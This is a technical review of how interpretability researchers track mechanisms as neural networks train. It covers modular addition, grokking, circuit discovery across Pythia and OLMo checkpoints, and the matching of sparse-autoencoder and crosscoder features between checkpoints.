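The effect of weight decay depends on the stage of training. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly raised or lowered weight decay and recorded when the network generalised. They did this at nearly 24,000 points in 70 training runs on three tasks, one of them modular addition. Soon after the network had fitted the training data, the size and direction of the change had no consistent relation to when the network generalised. Later, but still before test accuracy improved, stronger decay made the network generalise sooner and weaker decay delayed it. Weight decay therefore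 seems to control the speed of generalisation only after the network has moved some way towards a general solution.

### Do other networks learn the same algorithm?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours and concluded that the networks could learn different algorithms. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which adds the angles of two points on a circle, the Clock. The alternative, the Pizza, averages the two points instead.

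On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line through 2 and 8. So do the points halfway between 12 and 4 and between 7 and 9. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so the line is enough to identify the answer. The averaging needs no multiplication, and the later steps need only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can calculate easily. But the halfway point is at the centre of the circle for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Near the centre, the network can't tell which line the point is on. The scores show this weakness:

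Clock: score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in a network whose attention always weighted the two numbers equally. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its logits, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. Using several circles can help, because two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. This network solved 33 percent of the sums with one circle and 91 percent with three.

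Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. Networks where they could depend on it more tended to learn the Clock, though wider networks switched to it only at higher levels of dependence. Many networks learned neither the Clock nor the Pizza in a clean form. Of the one-layer transformers that solved every test pair, only 34 percent had number embeddings that passed a strict test for circles.

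Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. In both kinds of network, these inputs formed the same filled disc, the shape that comes from averaging two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, doesn't occur in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both as versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

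This dispute is mainly about how the network combines the waves for a with those for b. All sides agree that it represents the numbers as waves, and there is recent evidence that this is common. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained networks on modular arithmetic written in two invented languages. They analysed 100 networks that had learned the task well, and in every one, deleting the chosen Fourier directions lowered accuracy by at least 96 percentage points.

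Restricted loss can be computed without knowing how the network combines the waves, because it uses only the logits. But Nanda and colleagues' version keeps only waves in a + b, so it would discard part of the output of any network whose logits also depend on a − b. The right progress measure can therefore differ even between networks that have learned the same task.

### Which frequencies survive

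The five key frequencies are specific to one run. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks from other seeds, they ended with three or four key frequencies, mostly different ones. A network's random initial embeddings contain a little of every frequency, and training strengthens a few while the others fade.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this selection in a simpler network without attention, where typically three to five frequencies survived. To find out why some frequencies survived and others didn't, they trained the network many times from the same starting embeddings, randomly initializing the rest of the network each time, and counted how often each frequency survived. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived (a correlation of 0.85). Strengthening a frequency before training made it survive almost every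 time, so initial strength was a cause of survival.

A frequency's initial strength and its rate of change at step 4 together correctly predicted whether it would survive 84 percent of the time. But in some runs, a frequency that had started near zero recovered. Some pairs of frequencies also helped each other grow, as one might expect, since the task could not be solved with a single circle but could be with three.

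He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced the competition between frequencies to individual neurons. In a simplified setting, they proved that one frequency in each neuron outgrows the rest. The winning frequency starts out strong, with its input and output waves already close to the right alignment. It can differ between neurons, and in their network of 512 neurons, trained on all sums modulo 23, every possible frequency won in at least one neuron.

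A harder question is why training produces waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can solve modular addition. It tries to derive their growth from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that waves are the right description.

### Ordinary addition, one digit at a time

Modular addition treats every number as a separate symbol, so it involves no digits or carrying. Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary sums of two five-digit numbers, with each digit as its own token. The average loss fell in several bumps, and when plotted separately, the loss on each answer token had its own sudden drop. The first token began to improve at around step 150 and the second at around step 270. The second drop was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of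 the first.

This network trained on new random sums at every step, so it had nothing to memorise. Its training and test losses fell together, without the delay seen in grokking. When the researchers limited it to 700 sums, the delay appeared. The sudden drops in loss therefore don't depend on grokking, which also needs a small, repeated set of examples.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, explained some of what happens within each digit. They sorted sums by what a column requires. In the simplest case, the model only has to add the column's two digits and drop any ten. In others, it also has to add a carry from the column to the right. For a typical middle digit, the loss on both kinds started high and fell quickly, but it fell faster when there was no carry to add.

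Separate parts of the finished network handled these skills. Ablating the head that added the digits raised the loss on sums without a carry from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. The network failed on rare sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry from the units passes through two columns whose digits add up to 9. Because the network writes the leading 1 first, it has to trace the carry through all the columns before it writes anything, and it could not do this reliably.

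Digits can have separate loss curves and still depend on one another. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000. It learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, which is the reverse of the order a person would work in. The network learned the digits in the same order even when it was trained to write its answers backwards, units first.

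They explain this by what the network can learn from one input digit at a time. If one of the numbers begins with 9, the total is probably large, which helps predict the thousands digit. But knowing that one number ends in 6 doesn't help predict the last digit of the total until the carry is known, because the other last digits are random. With only two numbers, if one ends in 6 and the units column produces no carry, the other must end in 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the total ends in 6, 7, 8 or 9. Learning the higher digits gives the network information about carries, which makes the lower digits easier to learn.

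To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of the training answers with a random one. The network then failed to learn the lower digits, even though their labels were still correct. The random labels themselves might have disrupted training, so in another run they kept all the answers correct and left the thousands digit out of the loss. The error on each of the three lower digits stayed near 90 percent, as bad as guessing. Both tests used answers written backwards, so the network wrote the lower digits before the thousands digit, even though it needed training on the thousands digit to learn them.

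### An addition module that forms before its inputs are connected

The attention heads in a language model have to find the numbers in a text before the MLP layers can add them. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) built a small version of this problem in *Assign and Add*. Their two-layer transformer reads assignments such as c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, followed by a sum such as b + 19. It has to look up b and output 36. All sums are modulo 59, and some contain two variables or none.

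In the finished network, the first attention layer links each assigned number to its variable. The second uses these links to fetch the numbers to be added, and the MLP after it adds them using waves. This MLP receives nearly the same input whether a sum is written with variables or plain numbers.

Because these parts are separate, Exoo and colleagues could measure each one before the others worked. To test the addition module, they gave the MLP the two numbers in the form the second attention layer would deliver. To test the routing, they checked whether each attention layer attended to the right tokens. They also trained a simple classifier to read the variable's name at the position of its assigned number.

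The addition module formed first. By step 5,000, the network could add plain numbers, including pairs it had never seen, but could not yet handle variables reliably. Accuracy on sums with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the attention layers began to fetch the right numbers. This routing had begun to form earlier, since the classifier could already identify the variable about 80 percent of the time by the end of the first stage.

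Another jump came between steps 14,500 and 16,000. Until then, the network had failed on sums where the variable b was in a position excluded from the training data. The addition module was already working, but the attention layers didn't fetch b's value. A second run had the same jumps at different times, and its late difficulty involved a different variable.

A mathematical analysis of a simplified version suggests why addition might come first. Once the MLP can add, fetching the right number improves the answer, so training strengthens the attention that fetches it. But the analysis assumes that the addition module already exists and does not rule out the reverse order. The data may also contribute, because plain sums let the network practise addition before it can use variables. Similarly, a language model checkpoint could fail at word problems or code even though the part that adds already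 works.

### Why these measures do not carry over to language models

All of these measures depend on knowing the finished mechanism. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the mechanism at the end of training and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to identify the five key frequencies before they could calculate restricted loss. They also describe calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest, which doesn't require knowing the key frequencies but still requires knowing that the network adds with waves.

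Researchers do not yet know a language model's addition mechanism in this much detail. A measure based on the final circuit could also miss an earlier method of addition that the model later stopped using. In the modular network, excluded loss captured the memorised answers because they were the only alternative to the final circuit, but a language model could have several alternatives.

The measures also don't predict when performance will jump, and they can give very little warning. Nanda and colleagues found no value of restricted loss at which the network was bound to generalise. When Lin and Wang adapted the measure to the task of judging whether two numbers are both even or both odd, it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. One of their runs on this task took more than 9,000 epochs to generalise.

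Researchers can also keep or remove a circuit at each checkpoint of a language model, but it is harder to identify the same circuit each time. The wave cos(w(a + b)) has the same meaning throughout training because it is defined by the inputs. In a language model, researchers usually define a circuit by its attention heads and neurons, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 at the final checkpoint may have done something else earlier.

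## Finding the circuit again at each checkpoint: attention heads and neurons

A researcher can search each checkpoint from scratch and compare the resulting circuits, instead of tracing the final circuit backwards. This doesn't require knowing the mechanism in advance, so it can be used on language models. But it needs a way to rank the model's parts that takes little compute, and the researcher must decide carefully what counts as a change.

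### The procedure

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and pair each one with an altered version that has a different answer. For "47 + 63 =", the altered version can be another sum in the same format.
2. At each checkpoint, score every attention head, MLP layer or neuron by its estimated effect on the answer.
3. Keep the parts with the highest scores.
4. Measure the faithfulness of this set, and discard checkpoints at which the model can't yet do the task.
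5. Compare the sets from different checkpoints, usually by Jaccard similarity.

Researchers have used different rules to decide how many parts to keep. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, took a fixed share of the parts on each prompt, such as the top 10 percent, and then kept the parts selected on at least half of the prompts. Between checkpoints, the circuit's size can change under the 80 percent rule, whereas its faithfulness can change under a fixed share.

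The result of the faithfulness check depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, kept 67 heads of Qwen3-4B and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The circuit did better than random heads only when the averages came from closely matched prompts, not from ordinary text.

Jaccard similarity is the number of members two sets share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten heads that share five have a similarity of 5/15 = 0.33, so a similarity of a third can mean that half of each circuit is the same.

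### Scoring all the parts at once

Activation patching needs a separate run for each part, which is impractical for a model with more than 200,000 neurons and dozens of checkpoints. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer's log-probability L changes with each activation a:

score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L(x)/∂a_c

Here c is the part, x is the original prompt and x′ is the altered one. The formula assumes that the slope stays the same from the original prompt to the altered one. Suppose a neuron's contribution to L equals its activation up to 1, then stays at 1 for larger activations. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching the neuron lowers L by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the neuron's score is 0.

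Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids much of this error by averaging the slope over m points on the way from the altered prompt to the original:

score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a_c, for k = 0 to m − 1

Here z and z′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. Li and Subramani used m = 5. If the activation in the example rises in equal steps, the five points are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4. The score is then −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1. Li and Subramani used the method to score nodes, but it can also score edges, as Tigges and colleagues did.

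Relevance patching also multiplies an activation difference by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model:

score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L_rep/∂a_c

The copy gives the same outputs as the model, but for the gradient it treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, much as an attribution graph does. It also replaces each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. In the example, an activation of 3 gives an output of 1, so the ratio is 1/3 and the score is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is exactly right in this case.

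Relevance patching needs only one backward pass. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) scored all the MLP neurons of Pythia 1B at one token position in about 40 seconds, using 400 examples and one GPU. A version with integrated gradients took about two minutes. They used the scores only to pick candidate neurons, which they then tested by intervening on the model.

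### Heads are replaced while the algorithm stays

The best-known event in circuit development is the formation of induction heads, which copy whatever followed a token the last time it appeared. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* recounts a 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues that these heads appear in a sharp transition, which coincides with a bump in the loss curve and a sudden improvement in the model's use of earlier context. Tigges and colleagues report that the transition comes after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of different sizes.

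Tigges and colleagues extended this work from one type of head to whole circuits. They searched for the circuits behind four tasks at checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were choosing the right name in sentences about two people, choosing "he" or "she", completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. The heads needed for these tasks emerged at similar token counts in models of different sizes, at about the same time as the models learned the tasks.

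Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for predicting the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday") lost that function, and a head in another layer took it on. The model's performance stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues suggest that other parts may compensate for a lost head, but they did not test how.

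To find out whether the algorithm changed too, the researchers worked out how the finished model chooses between the two names. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others pass this information to the heads that copy names, steering them towards the name that appeared only once. Another group lowers the probability of the repeated name. For each connection in this chain, the researchers ablated the heads thought to be responsible and measured the effect as a share of the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed. This share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that write the answer. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads were replaced.

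This is good evidence that one algorithm outlasted the heads that carried it out. But Tigges and colleagues derived the algorithm from the model at the end of training and began testing it only once all the head types were present, so they couldn't have found an earlier, different method. Dahiya and Blondin's results suggest there was one, since Pythia 160M favoured the wrong name at step 2,000. Tigges and colleagues also tested the algorithm's stability on only one of their four tasks.

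### Induction heads that leave the list but not the circuit

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* follows induction heads and attention sinks (heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text) in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. The paper uses a simple screen rather than attribution. Each model receives random tokens in which one pair repeats, and a head counts as an induction head if it attends to the correct token at least 50 times as much as to a typical other token.

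| Model | At least three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks | Similarity of first and final induction circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 419 billion | 0.29 |

The paper concludes that induction heads and attention sinks form in two separate transitions, with sinks forming after 10 to 20 times as many tokens in the two OLMo models. The gap depends partly on the milestones, because the one for induction heads requires only three heads, while the one for sinks requires half of all heads. OLMoE's first sinks appear at the same checkpoint as its induction heads, which is also its earliest public checkpoint. The evidence that sinks take longer to spread is therefore stronger than the evidence that they start later.

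The overlap of about a third also has different causes in different models. In OLMo, no induction head dropped out, so the low similarity comes entirely from the number of heads growing from one to three. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to the correct token 165 and 156 times as much as to others, but by the end these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. Adding or removing one head changes the similarity a lot in circuits this small, although the similarity stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

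Ablation showed that some heads that failed the screen still mattered, while others did not. In Pythia, three early induction heads turned into attention sinks, and removing all three at the end of training had no measurable effect on the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Pythia's strongest early induction head kept its role throughout. In OLMoE, one former induction head had begun attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is an earlier step in the induction mechanism. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, from only 4 to 5 percent. Another OLMoE head had never passed the induction screen, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

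The screen therefore exaggerates the turnover, because it detects only one attention pattern and misses heads that support induction in another way. Each model was also trained only once, so the set of heads that dropped out may be specific to that run.

### A grammar circuit that moves and shrinks

Yao and colleagues studied how Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to predict "are", although the nearest noun is singular. It must detect that "keys" is plural, carry this information to the last token and output the matching verb.

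Their measures compare the log-probabilities of the two verbs. Let G be the average lead of the correct verb, which was 3.48 for the finished Pythia 1B. Necessity is the share of this lead that disappears when the circuit's activations are replaced with averages. Sufficiency is based on swapping in activations from the sentence with the other subject ("The key to the cabinet"), and measures how far this moves the model towards the other verb:

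necessity = (G − G after averaging) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G for the other sentence)

For the final circuit, averaging reduced the lead to 0.76 and swapping reversed it to −2.29. Necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78 percent, and sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83 percent.

Pythia 1B could do the task by step 2,000, with an accuracy of 99.0 percent. At the end of training it scored 94.8 percent. In between, the circuit changed a great deal. The table gives the number of neurons at the subject that were needed for 50 percent necessity and sufficiency, followed by the lower of the two measures for each of three heads:

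| Step | Neurons | Head 7, layer 15 | Head 2, layer 15 | Head 7, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | Under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The main route moved from layer 15 to layer 13 over tens of thousands of steps. Yao and colleagues also tested which head carried each important neuron's signal. They intervened on the neuron while holding fixed the input that the head received from it. As the head in layer 13 took over, it came to carry the signals of most of the important neurons.

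The neuron counts are estimates interpolated from tests at powers of two, so the rise from 21 to 41 may not mean much. The fall from 555 is too large to be explained by interpolation, and it doesn't seem to come from the scoring method either. With each of two versions of relevance patching, the top 16 neurons recovered less than a fifth of the effect of a pool of 1,024 neurons at step 2,000, but more than half at the end of training.

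Jaccard similarity would be a misleading measure of this change. Of the 83 neurons in the set at step 5,000, 70 (84 percent) were already among the 555 at step 2,000. Yet the similarity between the two sets is only 70 / (555 + 83 − 70) = 0.12, which would suggest almost complete replacement. Between steps 8,000 and 18,000 the similarity was only 0.5, although every neuron in the smaller set was also in the larger one. It is therefore better to report the sizes of both sets and the number of shared neurons along with the similarity.

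The leading head changed in six of the ten runs of Pythia 410M, with no consistent direction, and no run kept the same top three heads from step 2,000 to the end. In the eight runs without loss spikes, the number of important neurons fell from 345–766 to 6–58. The other two runs had loss spikes late in training, and their neuron counts rose sharply at the same time. In one of them, none of the 12 important neurons at step 50,000 was in the final set of 30, even though the spike hadn't made the model worse at agreement.

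### The order of parts in an in-context-learning circuit

The parts of some circuits appear in stages. Gao and Gao studied prompts that list sentences, each followed by a label, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. The labels are made up, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, so the model can't have learned their meanings in training and has to work them out from the prompt.

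In three finished models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, heads in the middle layers write the type of each sentence into the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to labels whose sentence type matches the new sentence and copy them. If no label has appeared twice, the readers attend mainly to the start of the prompt and favour no label, which Gao and Gao call the null action. An attention sink can therefore be useful because it gives heads somewhere to attend when they have nothing to copy.

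Across the checkpoints of OLMo 2, the model first learned to copy a repeated label, then developed the null action, and finally the readers became selective for the right type of sentence. The 1-billion-parameter model never developed this selectivity and never learned the task. Gao and Gao argue that the order follows from what each part depends on, because the model can't suppress copying before it can copy, or match sentence types before the labels contain them. This is plausible, but observing the order in one model family doesn't establish it. In a small transformer that they trained from scratch, the signal that switches the readers on and off appeared only when training penalised copying, so the other parts don't automatically produce it.

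The same study found a problem with tracking only the strongest individual heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, Gao and Gao ablated each of 288 heads separately, and none changed the correct label's log-probability lead by more than 0.12. Ablating 24 of these heads together raised the lead by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. A group like this could form or disappear during training without any single head's score changing much.

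### Overlap that has little to do with the task

A more basic reason for caution is that the choice of method can affect which parts are in a circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five finished models, using both EAP-IG and relevance patching. When the units were attention heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56.

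Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP layers that almost every task needs. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, and its EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of them. If two circuits each contained 22 of the 26, chosen at random, they would share about 18.6 on average and have a similarity of about 0.73. Li and Subramani measured similarities from 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks in the Gemma 2 models, so these similarities are not evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

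Ablation led to the same conclusion. On average, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink.

For a study of training, this means that a high similarity between two checkpoints doesn't show that the circuit for addition stayed the same. It may only show that the model kept using the same general-purpose layers. A low similarity doesn't show that the circuit changed either, because the scores may be noisy. A researcher needs comparisons that show how large each of these effects is. With invented numbers:

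| Circuits compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Addition at steps 10,000 and 100,000 | 0.50 |
| Addition at step 100,000, found with two separate sets of prompts | 0.85 |
| Addition and verb agreement at step 100,000 | 0.48 |

The similarity of 0.85 between the two sets of prompts shows how much variation comes from the choice of prompts. The similarity of 0.50 between checkpoints is far lower, so the addition circuit probably changed. But 0.50 is hardly more than the similarity between two unrelated tasks, so there is little evidence that anything specific to addition survived. If the two sets of prompts had given 0.52, there would be no good evidence of a change. The two sets should also be compared at the earlier checkpoint, because scores may be noisier when the model is still bad at the task.

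It is safer to use the same attribution method at every checkpoint, since switching from EAP-IG to relevance patching could make an unchanged circuit appear to change a lot. It is safer still to run both methods at every checkpoint and check whether both show a change, even if they identify different parts of the circuit.

The researcher should also ablate the earlier circuit in the later model, and compare the damage with the damage from ablating another task's circuit and a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. The random set is important in small models. Li and Subramani analysed ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, which has only 272 heads and MLP layers. After the final stage of training, ablating the circuit for a multiple-choice task about colours lowered accuracy from above 90 percent to about 30 percent. But ablating a random set of the same size lowered it to between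 38 and 63 percent. When they used smaller circuits, the random sets did as much damage as the circuit.

At the checkpoints from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, ablating the circuit for choosing between two names did more damage than ablating random parts, by 50 to 70 percent of the model's accuracy. After the final stage, which used new data and a falling learning rate, the difference was only 9 to 13 percent. The task may have come to depend on more parts or on different ones, but the ablations can't show which.

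By this standard, the Jaccard curves in Tigges and colleagues' study are hard to interpret because they lack a comparison between tasks. Their tests of what individual heads do are less affected by this problem. Yao and colleagues' findings are stronger because the team repeated the search in several training runs, tried different scoring methods and tested the selected parts by intervention.

### The case for neurons, and the doubts

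Circuits for different tasks overlap much less when they are made of individual neurons. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with individual MLP neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 percentage points more damage than removing another task's circuit. Almost no pair of tasks shared many neurons, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

This adds to the case for neurons that Arora and colleagues and researchers at Goodfire made in 2026. Neurons also make it easier to compare checkpoints, because they avoid the risk that two transcoders have divided up the same computation differently. A few neurons can be enough. Yao and colleagues' final circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, and has a necessity of 78 percent. They found it using sentences with one structure, but it also worked on other structures and on sentences from Wikipedia,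 with a necessity of 67 to 86 percent. They chose and pruned these neurons partly by hand, so the result shows that a small circuit exists, but not that an automatic search would find it at every checkpoint.

The main doubt is whether the same neurons matter across prompts. For each prompt, Li and Subramani took the top 10 percent of neurons and checked how many also appeared on at least half of the other prompts for the same task. The median was about 4 percent, compared with 78 to 89 percent for heads and MLP layers. If the important neurons differ this much between prompts at one checkpoint, finding a different set at the next checkpoint is weak evidence that the model changed.

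The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Ten percent of a model's neurons is more than 20,000, and most of these probably matter very little. Even Li and Subramani's smallest circuits, with 1 percent of the neurons, had more than 2,000 on each prompt. Yao and colleagues averaged the scores over many similar sentences and looked at a few dozen neurons. Methods also agree better at this scale. Relevance patching and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. But two versions of relevance patching that Yao and colleagues compared shared 42 of their top 50 neurons and only 356 of their top 1,024. The top of a ranking therefore seems much more reliable than the rest.

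Some tasks may not have a stable core of neurons. When Li and Subramani removed the neurons shared across prompts for the name task, accuracy didn't change. Learned features gave much the same result for that task in Gemma 2 2B, so the problem isn't limited to neurons. A circuit made only of neurons also leaves out attention, so it couldn't have shown the move from layer 15 to layer 13 in Pythia 1B.

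Finally, a neuron that is in the circuit at two checkpoints counts as shared even if its function has changed between them. For addition, a researcher can check for such a change by making an operand plot of the neuron at each checkpoint and finding which answers it promotes.

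## Matching learned features and attribution graphs between checkpoints

Learned features have no fixed place in the network from one checkpoint to the next, whereas neurons do, even if their function changes. Suppose a researcher trains one transcoder on the checkpoint at step 10,000 and another on the checkpoint at step 20,000, then uses each to build an attribution graph for "36 + 59 =". Feature 4,112 in one graph does not correspond to feature 4,112 in the other, because the numbering depends on each transcoder's random starting weights. If the later graph has a feature with no counterpart in the earlier one, the model may have learned something new, or the two transcoders may have divided up the same activations differently.

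### How much two dictionaries differ by chance

Most evidence on this problem comes from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting an MLP layer's output. An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights.

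Paulo and Belrose matched features between dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the features' encoder vectors and once on their decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the features were shared, and the share was 30 percent for dictionaries of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B.

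As with circuits, comparing checkpoints requires a baseline. If 35 percent of the features at step 10,000 have a match at step 20,000, but two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint share only 42 percent of their features, the model itself may have changed very little.

Some unmatched features have clear and accurate descriptions, so they are not all noise, but they may matter less than the matched ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing these unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. This was true even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable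 features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones were active.

The unstable features also lay in much the same low-dimensional subspace in every run. Two dictionaries can apparently describe the same region of the activations with different axes. Comparing the subspaces could therefore reveal continuity between checkpoints that matching individual features would miss.

### One set of features for many checkpoints

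A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to follow features across layers and to compare different models. For a set of checkpoints c, the calculation is:

feature activations: f(x) = ReLU(sum over c of E_c · a_c(x) + b)

reconstruction for checkpoint c: â_c(x) = D_c · f(x) + b_c

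Here a_c(x) is the activation of checkpoint c on token x of some text that all the checkpoints read. Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_c and decoder D_c, but the feature activations f are common to all of them. Training minimises

loss = sum over c of ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ × sum over c and i of f_i(x) × ‖D_c,i‖

where D_c,i is the vector that feature i writes for checkpoint c. If a checkpoint doesn't represent the feature, a long vector there would add to both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The length of the vector, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly each checkpoint represents the feature.

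The penalty adds up a feature's norms from the different checkpoints. If a feature has a norm of 1 at two checkpoints, its penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 times its activation, the same as for two separate features that each exist at one checkpoint. A penalty on the length of the two concatenated vectors, like the one for cross-layer transcoders, would favour merging features that don't belong together.

### Dating a feature from its decoder norms

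Two invented features show how to read the norms:

| Step | Norm of "sum ends in 5" | Norm of "plus sign" | Cosine similarity of "plus sign" to its direction at step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The "sum ends in 5" feature emerged between steps 2,000 and 4,000, when its norm passed half its maximum, and the norm peaked at step 8,000. Linear interpolation between the two checkpoints puts the half-maximum point at about step 3,140, but the norm may not have grown linearly. Studies should state whether they date a feature by its rise or its peak, because the two can be far apart.

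The "plus sign" feature was present throughout, but its direction changed. A researcher who matched features by direction would conclude that one feature had vanished after step 1,000 and another had replaced it. A crosscoder can treat them as one feature because it identifies a feature by the inputs that activate it. The model may still have changed in an important way, since later layers must read the feature from its new direction.

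### A shared turning point in Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues applied crosscoders to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. They studied a middle layer in each of the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, using dictionaries of up to 98,304 features.

Some features were already present in the untrained network. They weakened abruptly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so these features typically lasted for almost all the rest of training.

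Ge and colleagues also found that feature directions changed sharply around step 1,000, with the directions before and after nearly perpendicular, and then rotated slowly. However, they measured features that emerge during training, many of which barely exist before step 1,000. The vectors for those features have almost no length at that stage, so their early directions may be mostly noise. The evidence that many features emerge together is therefore stronger than the evidence that established features suddenly rotate.

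The timing was the same in two more training runs of Pythia 160M, in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, and when the researchers used different text or half as many checkpoints. The timing also fits what the models were learning. Before the turning point, their predictions quickly approached the true frequencies of single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the loss came close to the lowest value possible using those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues conclude that training begins with a statistical learning phase, and that features form once the model has little left to gain from token frequencies.

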